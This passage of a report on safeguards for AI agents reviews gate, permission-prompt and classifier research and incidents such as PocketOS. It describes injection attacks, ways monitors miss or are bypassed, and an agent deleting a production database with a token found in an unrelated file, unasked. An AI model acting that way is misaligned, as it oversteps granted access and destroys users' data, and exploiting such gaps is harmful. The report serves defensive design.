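A gate can also improve an agent's work, although those AgentDojo results suggest that gates make agents safer but reduce the work they complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that Liu used. The agent has a written airline policy, but its tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. A run succeeds only if the database is correct at the end. In 78 percent of failed runs, no tool reported an error even though the database was wrong.

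Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short Python functions that read the database and check one policy rule each. The cancellation gate checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 tasks, with and without the gates. Its success rate was 29.6 percent without the gates and 42.0 percent with them, and repeating the experiment with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same improvement. The share of tasks it would be expected to complete five times in a row rose from 8 to 26 percent.

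Success rose because a forbidden change usually spoils the final database. Blocking the change leaves the database intact and lets the agent try again. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent.

GPT-4o mini is an old, weak model, but stronger ones also benefited. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, although Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark with its own rules. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks.

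Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution and found that the four gates differed greatly in quality. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. When they removed the baggage gate from a set of five, the success rate rose by three percentage points. Fixed code gives the same result every time, which makes errors in a rule easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

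Two features of the experiment may have inflated the results. The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for, and each denial included the reason for the block, which may have helped the agent as much as the block itself. In one task, though, the agent repeatedly ran into the same denial despite the explanation and failed all five runs.

### Turning a written policy into rules

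Someone has to write and maintain each of these gates. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules automatically. A program splits the policy into clauses. A language model then makes five attempts at proposing rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions and from the agent's tools. The compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produce, and ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that can't work. Once the agent is running, no model takes part in the checks, and an average decision takes about three microseconds.

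The repair step matters because a gate executes a defective rule as written. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools used to authenticate customers, so no conversation could have continued. The compiler found defects of this general kind in 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the proposed retail rules.

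Other defective rules have a valid structure but the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over runs recorded without a gate. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The shop could test its own rules on past tickets the same way before enforcing them.

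A rule can also fail by never blocking anything. In a workplace-chat test, an early version of the compiler applied a rule about an argument named "recipient" to tools that had no such argument, so the rule never took effect, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Users have no reason to complain about such a rule, as they would about one that blocks everything.

On τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues used separate, hand-written rules to count policy violations. With the gate, the share of the agent's completed changes that violated policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on retail tasks. The 66.3 percent figure drops to 36.8 percent if one customer confirmation can cover several announced changes. Task success rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent on airline tasks and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent on retail tasks, but both differences could be due to chance. The gate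 more clearly improved the agent's consistency over repeated airline runs.

They also tested the compiled rules against AgentDojo's injection attacks, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as the agent.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks succeed, no gate | Attacks succeed, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
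| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The gate made the chat agent almost useless. Many of its rules allow an action only if the user named the action's target, but legitimate chat tasks often require the agent to find the target by reading something. Such rules would also fail at the shop, because a request like "Please resolve ticket 4812" doesn't include an account or an email address. The gate would block nearly everything the agent needs to do. The shop's rules have to rely on its own records, such as the address on file.

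Injections can do harm even when the attack success rate is zero. In 8 of 288 banking cases, the agent followed the injected text's instructions to pay someone the user had paid before. The policy permits payments to known recipients, so the gate allowed them. AgentDojo has no written security policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after seeing its effect on harmless tasks. The results might be worse with a company's existing policy.

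### Gates that use a model's judgment

Code can't easily check whether a customer agreed to a cancellation or only asked about one. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines code with a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The model gives each answer a probability, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 percent or lower.

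One experiment separated the two parts, using GPT-4.1 as the agent and running each of the 50 airline tasks once.

| Gate | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Return every proposed change once, without checking it | 50.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement, although the smaller differences are uncertain because each task was run only once. With a different agent model, gpt-oss-120b, returning proposals at random improved consistency as much as the real gate did. For that agent, the chance to reconsider may have mattered more than which proposals were returned.

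JevAct can't guarantee that a forbidden call won't run. After rejecting two proposed changes, it lets the next one through unchecked, so an agent that keeps trying will succeed. This suits a system meant to improve task completion, which is what the experiments measured. To prevent irreversible deletions, the system would need to deny the call or ask a person instead of letting it through.

A model's judgment also takes time and money. JevAct's specialised judge cost about 0.2 cents per task in these tests, compared with 1.6 to 2.3 cents for commercial general-purpose models. Yu and colleagues built a gate that has a language model read the conversation before each change. Its runs averaged 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds for their compiled rules, with no clear difference in task success.

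Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with a model-based check for coding agents, Claude Code's Auto Mode running on Claude Sonnet 5. Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of harmless runs. With Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked 3.5 percent of harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks, 89.2 percent. It missed attacks inside scripts because it saw the command that started a script but not what the script would do.

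The comparison favours Tether because the researchers chose runs that Tether could model. They estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require understanding content. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it has permission to edit. Tether can't detect this by tracking how data moves, but a model that reads the code might. Fixed rules and model judgments cover different attacks, so a developer has a reason to use both.

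### Fixed rules that use facts from a model

Researchers have also tried to use a model's ability to read without giving it the final decision. Progent and CaMeL, both from 2025, were earlier steps towards this. Progent checks each call against fixed rules about tools and arguments, and can have a model write those rules for each task. CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. It plans the work from the user's request and tracks where data comes from, so a web page can supply a value but can't add a step to the plan.

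Both designs work less well when the user's request leaves out important details. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it reduced attack success from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 79.2 to 62.5 percent. In all 16 attacks that still succeeded, the user hadn't named the recipient's account. One user had asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and rules based on that request couldn't specify the correct account.

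*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract specific facts about a tool call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model must choose each answer from a fixed set of values. Fixed rules then determine whether the call may run. Before deployment, a solver program searches for combinations of facts for which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the developers have to revise the rules.

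Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with the earlier systems on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDojo harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeed | AgentDyn harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
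| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov left the agent much more useful on AgentDyn than the other defences did. But Zhang and colleagues had developed its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half. When they applied the rules from one benchmark to the other, the agent's completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 10.0 percent on AgentDyn and 22.4 percent on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded, mainly because the gate blocked most unfamiliar work. A company would have to develop such rules on its own tasks.

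The CaMeL figures may also reflect how Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their tests. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported 77 percent task completion in their main configuration, versus 84 percent without a defence.

Fixed rules are only as reliable as the facts they receive. Suppose a hostile ticket says the shop has verified a new email address, and the agent repeats this in its own words. If the gate treats the agent's statement as a fact, the attacker has in effect approved the recipient. ActGov's extracting model could make a similar mistake if the ticket misled it.

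NOMOS accepts facts only from the user's messages and from fields in tool results, and ignores the agent's claims. Yu and colleagues tested this with injections containing the claim that the account holder had approved the transfer. None of the 144 attacks got money to the attacker's account. The shop also has to choose fields carefully, because a ticket is a tool result too. The address on the customer's account is much better evidence than an address in the text of the ticket.

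### Permitted calls with the wrong target

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and asks to delete account 970 instead of 907. Account 970 belongs to another customer, who has just registered and hasn't ordered anything. The request matches one account with no orders, so it passes both the bulk-deletion rule and the extra rule for accounts with orders, and the gate would allow the deletion.

Errors like this were common in *Think Before You Act*, which examined 101 incorrect changes and found that 42 failed none of the questions compiled from the policy. The policy described what the airline permits, and a permitted change can still differ from what the customer asked for.

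Comparing a tool call's target with the user's request helps, but the comparison can approve the wrong target. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate blocked that deletion, and the agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the request contained the number 1, although only as the number of a list item.

The shop could require that an account number come from a database query about the ticket's customer, which would stop the deletion of account 970. But if the customer had two empty accounts and wanted the newer one removed, the rule would permit deleting either. To prevent the wrong deletion, the gate would need to interpret the ticket, or an employee would need to check the choice.

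### Commands that are hard to classify

The deletion rule works because `delete_accounts` has a clear meaning and a filter that the gate can test. Many agents also have a general shell tool, which runs any command the agent writes. The same deletion could then reach the gate as `python tidy_accounts.py`, whose text doesn't show that it deletes anything.

Tether deals with this by running the command before deciding whether to accept its effects. It keeps the command's changes in a temporary layer over the computer's files and records the command's requests to the operating system. A proxy, a program between the computer and the network, holds outgoing traffic. If the policy permits everything the command tries to do, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. Recording the requests noticeably slowed the researchers' experiments, although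 faster methods exist.

The method depends on recognising every way of moving data. Sistla and colleagues had another model try to defeat Tether and found that early versions missed cases such as hard links, which give one file a second name. The attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they fixed these gaps. They tested only actions that Tether was designed to model, so an attacker might still find actions it doesn't cover.

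Tether couldn't model some actions in detail, including database queries. It can block a script's connection to a database, but that would also block legitimate queries. For the shop, this means the gate can't check the most important part of a script's behaviour.

### Limits in the credential and the database

An agent with a shell may also be able to avoid the gate. If it finds the database password in a configuration file, it can run a script that connects directly and never calls `delete_accounts`. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges a similar gap in its own system, which offers no guarantee about network connections that bypass the software libraries it monitors.

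The database still receives the command whichever program sends it, so a limit in the database covers the gate, the shell and any script, provided they use the restricted credential. This makes complete mediation easier, because the shop only has to control what the credential permits and doesn't have to find every path to the data. The limit applies the principle of least privilege, which holds that each program should have only the permissions its work requires.

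The shop doesn't have to remove the right to delete entirely, because databases allow narrower permissions. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write a function that deletes one account by number and refuses if the account has orders. The function can run with its owner's permissions, so the agent needs only the right to call it:

```
REVOKE DELETE ON accounts, orders FROM support_agent;
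GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION remove_empty_account(integer)
      TO support_agent;
```

The agent can now remove account 907 but not account 311, even from a script that bypasses the gate. A foreign-key constraint similarly blocks the deletion of an account while any order refers to it. The shop also has to limit updates, because an agent that can't delete a customer's record might still overwrite every field in it.

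Reddy and colleagues provide some evidence for putting rules close to the data. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools refuse many forbidden changes and return an error. Adding gates there didn't help. The agent completed 62.5 percent of runs without gates and 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues recommend skipping gates that duplicate a tool's checks or building the policy into the tool. Their test concerned tools, though, and a script that connects directly to a database would bypass a tool's checks too.

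Permissions can also reduce the damage from a call with the wrong target. PostgreSQL can restrict a credential to particular rows of a table, so the shop could give the agent a temporary credential for each ticket, limited to the records of the customer who filed it. The agent then couldn't delete account 970, as long as the deletion function applied the same restriction. It also couldn't read the customer list, so it couldn't send the list to an attacker with an approved address, which the email rule alone would allow.

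Database permissions can't determine whether an email is appropriate or which of two empty accounts the customer meant, so the shop still needs a gate for those decisions. The permissions also don't protect the database if the agent can find a stronger credential. If an administrator's password is in a file the agent can read, a script can use it to run any command the administrator could.

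## Approval prompts and blocking checks in deployed products

Most of the gates in those experiments were research prototypes. Commercial coding agents have a simpler one, the permission prompt. The harness shows the user each command before it runs and waits for them to approve or refuse it, so the prompt is a blocking check. How much harm it prevents depends on how often users refuse dangerous commands.

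### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, reports 97 percent. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

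The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review commands carefully, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

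The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Someone guarding a real customer database might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, users would still approve nearly six in ten dangerous commands.

In the earlier example of a shop without backups, mistakes cost an average of $5 per deletion and each approval cost 25 cents. An employee who refuses 13.6 percent of the mistaken deletions saves the shop 68 cents per deletion. This is more than the approval costs, but $4.32 of the expected loss remains. At a refusal rate of 5 percent, the savings fall to 25 cents per deletion, equal to the cost of the approval.

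People seem to give more thought to other kinds of question, such as whether to approve a plan. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer to write the code differently, so this doesn't mean that they would catch 39 percent of dangerous actions.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex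 run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. With such a rule, the shop's agent could run `python tidy_accounts.py` without a prompt.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts is auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic launched it in March 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while scripted runs still started in the manual mode. Auto mode works as follows:

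1. A detector scans each tool's output before the agent's model reads it. If the text looks like an injection, the system adds a warning to the prompt and passes the output along with it.
2. When the model proposes an action, fixed rules allow some kinds immediately, including file reads and edits inside the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is also a language model, examines the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
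4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

The screening in step 1 only adds a warning to the prompt, which the model may ignore, so it doesn't block anything. The exemption for project files in step 2 relies on version control, which lets developers review and reverse those edits.

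The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the outputs so that instructions planted in them couldn't reach it. But without them, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. At the shop, it would receive "Please resolve ticket 4812" and a request to delete account 907, but not the ticket in which the customer asked for the deletion.

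OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, takes the opposite approach. According to OpenAI, its reviewer typically receives relevant tool outputs and can look up missing context. The reviewer could therefore read the customer's request, but it could also read text that a hostile ticket aims at it.

Auto mode gives great weight to the user's instructions. In *Ajar* (2026), it allowed every call tested when the user's message contained an instruction to make that call. It therefore might not block a deletion if an employee typed "delete both accounts" by mistake. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a stricter category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users can also write fixed rules that forbid particular tools or commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, those rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

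### Error rates and the samples behind them

Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier when it launched auto mode:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

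The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant one for an agent that makes its own mistakes, but it is also the least certain. It represents about 9 misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The sample came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it excludes actions that nobody noticed.

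In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes outside tests of this problem, using 372 cases on each of three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. As the title indicates, the checkers did better when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

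Later tests found lower miss rates, but they used different material. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In a two-week exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo withheld some attacks for the retest so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. The synthetic attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use.

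Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without permission checks, with an average attack success rate of 0.09 percent, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70 percent, from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent.

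Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

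Trębacz and colleagues present OpenAI figures for an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review examined them instead and denied 7. The agent found another way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after 3.

In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent, so it rarely inconveniences users by rejecting what they would allow. But if people approve most dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, agreeing with them is weak evidence that the reviewer is safe.

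Trębacz and colleagues tested the safety of Auto-review on synthetic cases, where it denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, and this lower figure is the relevant one for a company worried about its database. They say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to deny. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't present Auto-review as protection against a model that is hiding its intentions.

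Vendors can measure things that outsiders can't, such as how a check performs on thousands of real tool calls. But they choose which tests to publish, and their own employees' work may differ from their customers'. *Ajar* could test auto mode only inside Claude Code, because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source, and it got no verdict on calls that the agent declined to make. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, so outsiders can inspect it more closely, but they still lack OpenAI's internal traffic.

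### Guardrails that run alongside the action

Auto mode and Auto-review hold an action until their check is complete. Other products use the word "guardrail" for checks that may not hold the action. For example, the default check on user input in OpenAI's agent toolkit runs in parallel with the model.

Suppose an employee types "Delete account 311" by mistake. The shop has a guardrail that rejects requests to delete accounts that have orders, and it takes two seconds to decide. The model takes one second to request the deletion. The table shows what happens after the employee's message in each of the two modes. The last column shows a different guardrail, attached to the deletion tool, which only looks up whether the account has orders and takes a tenth of a second. The times are invented.

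| Time | Parallel guardrail (default) | Blocking guardrail | Guardrail on the deletion tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Guardrail and model start | Guardrail starts, model waits | Model starts |
| 1.0 s | Model requests the deletion, and the harness runs it | Model is still waiting | Model requests the deletion, and the guardrail checks the database |
| 1.1 s | Account 311 is gone | Model is still waiting | Guardrail rejects the call |
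| 2.0 s | Guardrail raises the alarm and the run stops | Guardrail raises the alarm and the run stops | Model has received the rejection and can continue |

In the parallel mode, the guardrail reaches the right verdict nine-tenths of a second after the deletion.

Parallel and blocking guardrails raise the same error. OpenAI's sample code for a blocking guardrail handles that error by printing "Guardrail blocked the request." If a developer reused the code with a parallel guardrail, it would print the same message even if the agent had already deleted an account. An audit log built from these messages would record that deletion as blocked.

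Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent hands the ticket to a second agent that manages accounts, the second agent's input guardrail doesn't run. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect, as in the table's last column. This also limits the delay to the calls that need checking.

OpenAI's separate guardrail library divides its checks into a "preflight" stage that runs before the model, an "input" stage that runs in parallel with it, and an "output" stage. Only the preflight stage finishes before the model starts, though the name "input" could reasonably suggest that input checks do too. The library's version for agents checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, and by default it blocks a call that fails the check.

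### Filters that send text before checking it

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service offers a similar choice for text. Its filter looks for content such as hate, violence and personal information. By default, it holds the model's output in a buffer and releases each portion after checking it. In the asynchronous mode that Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes, the service sends text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the output within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

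In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends the words as the model produces them. The filter then identifies protected text in a passage from character 65 to character 1,056 of the exchange, and the output stops, but the user has already received that passage.

This filter wouldn't stop the shop's agent from deleting an account, because it checks text for harmful content, not the effects of actions. The filter matters if the agent chats live with customers. If the agent began listing other customers' addresses, 1,000 characters could hold about ten. Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to remove flagged text from the screen, but the customer may already have read or copied it.

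Microsoft used to limit this mode to customers it had approved. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as available to everyone, and recommends it when speed is critical and the application has other safeguards. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* documents the same two modes for Amazon Bedrock, also with blocking as the default. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, so the shop would lose that protection.

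### Delay, failed tasks and outages

Developers have good reason to avoid blocking checks, because a guardrail that takes two seconds delays every message, including harmless ones. In OpenAI's *Examples*, the "fast" program shows output while the guardrails run, and the "slow" one validates the output first. But the delay need not be long. Auto mode sends only suspicious actions to its slower stage, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes auto mode's effect on speed and cost as small.

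Auto mode also wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. The payroll company Gusto found a denial in about 10 percent of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false alarms alone could produce a figure that high. When Sistla and colleagues tested auto mode against Tether, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of harmless runs, which is also compatible with a low rate per action.

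When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try again, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. If each false alarm ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. A retry also gives the agent another chance to do harm, so both products stop the agent after repeated denials.

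A blocking check can also fail. If the shop's checker is available 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, the support agent stops if the check fails closed and runs unchecked if it fails open.

Azure's text filter fails open, even in a mode that normally blocks. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it. The service returns the usual success code and puts an error message in a field of the response. A developer who doesn't check that field will treat unfiltered text as filtered. For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

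Claude Code takes a third option and falls back to manual approval if auto mode isn't available when a session starts. This keeps a blocking check in place and lets work continue, but it depends on human reviewers, who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The shop could also make the choice separately for each action, letting the agent read tickets during an outage but not delete accounts or send email.

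### How common the controls are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of these controls. It covers 30 widely used or commercially significant agents available by the end of 2025 and records what public documents revealed about each. These include chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which companies build their own agents.

| Documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
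|---|---|
| The user can pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on the tools' permissions or possible actions | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Confirmation before high-risk steps such as payments (browser agents) | 4 |
| Confirmation before file edits and commands (developer tools) | 3 |
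| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |

These counts reflect only what companies document. Staufer and colleagues didn't test whether any control worked, and a company may have safeguards that it doesn't describe. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also predates auto mode and Auto-review.

These figures give little support to the ISACA contributor's claim that most corporate deployments have "instrumentation without intervention", because 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a usage limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. The index covers products, though, while the claim is about how companies deploy them.

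Customers of agent-building platforms often have to set up the safeguards themselves. Seven of the 13 business platforms described options for guardrails but no sandbox. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this off for agents that start automatically. The index doesn't cover how many customers do so.

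## Incident reports: agents that destroyed production data

A few people whose agents destroyed live data have described what happened in enough detail to compare it with the controls covered so far. Their accounts show how much damage can follow when a control is missing, which counts of documented features can't show. In the three main cases below, the agent had been given written instructions that should have prevented the damage, but no check outside the model enforced them.

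### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. Together with Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, it gives this sequence, based on posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane:

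1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details in staging.
3. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a storage disk in the cloud. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program has permission to act. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.
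5. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's API accepted the token and did not ask for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database as well as its backups, and both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

The token gave far more access than PocketOS had realised. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane wrote that the company had created it to add and remove web domains. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account and concedes that Railway's setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

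Crane and Railway disagree about whether a suitable token was available. Crane complained that Railway's command-line tokens have blanket permissions, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that users can restrict to one environment, such as staging. That restriction doesn't limit which operations a token can perform, which Crane also wanted. The domains probably belonged to the live service. If so, the token needed access to production, and even one restricted to that environment might still have deleted the production volume. Railway also offers finer permissions, but Abdelwahab says these are meant for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

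### Three days without the data

The deletion had finished before anyone could respond, so the outcome depended on how much of it Railway or PocketOS could reverse. At first they could reverse very little. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

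More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the rest. The AI-written summary in an OECD incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes this as a 30-hour outage, but the missing data took longer to return. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces a message Crane wrote on 27 April, three days after the deletion, announcing that Railway had recovered the data.

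Copies of the data had survived. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre. The deletion had made the volume's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, he adds. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer believed someone was already handling the request. The company resolved the request after Crane contacted its chief executive directly. The delay was at least partly organisational, and a company would not discover this kind of problem by testing only whether its backups exist.

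PocketOS recovered its data after a widely read public complaint and direct contact with Railway's chief executive, and other customers may not get the same result. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

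### Railway's change to delayed deletion

Railway already guarded against this kind of mistake by waiting 48 hours before erasing a volume that a user deleted from the dashboard. An earlier article by Abdelwahab describes the software, which delays deletion by default and marks the volume with the time it should be deleted. The agent's request went to an older part of the API that skipped the delay. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, Railway lacked complete mediation because one path to the data bypassed the protection.

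After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. If the agent made the same request now, PocketOS would have 48 hours to cancel it.

*Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a support thread from August 2026, describes the new arrangement in use. A customer reports that Railway's API confirms deletions that never happen. Railway replies that the deletions did work, that the volumes remain visible for 48 hours, and that it emailed a restoration link when the deletion was queued. The email is a record that reaches a person while they can still prevent the loss. The customer had assumed the deletion failed because the volume was still visible and kept repeating the command, a mistake an agent could easily make too.

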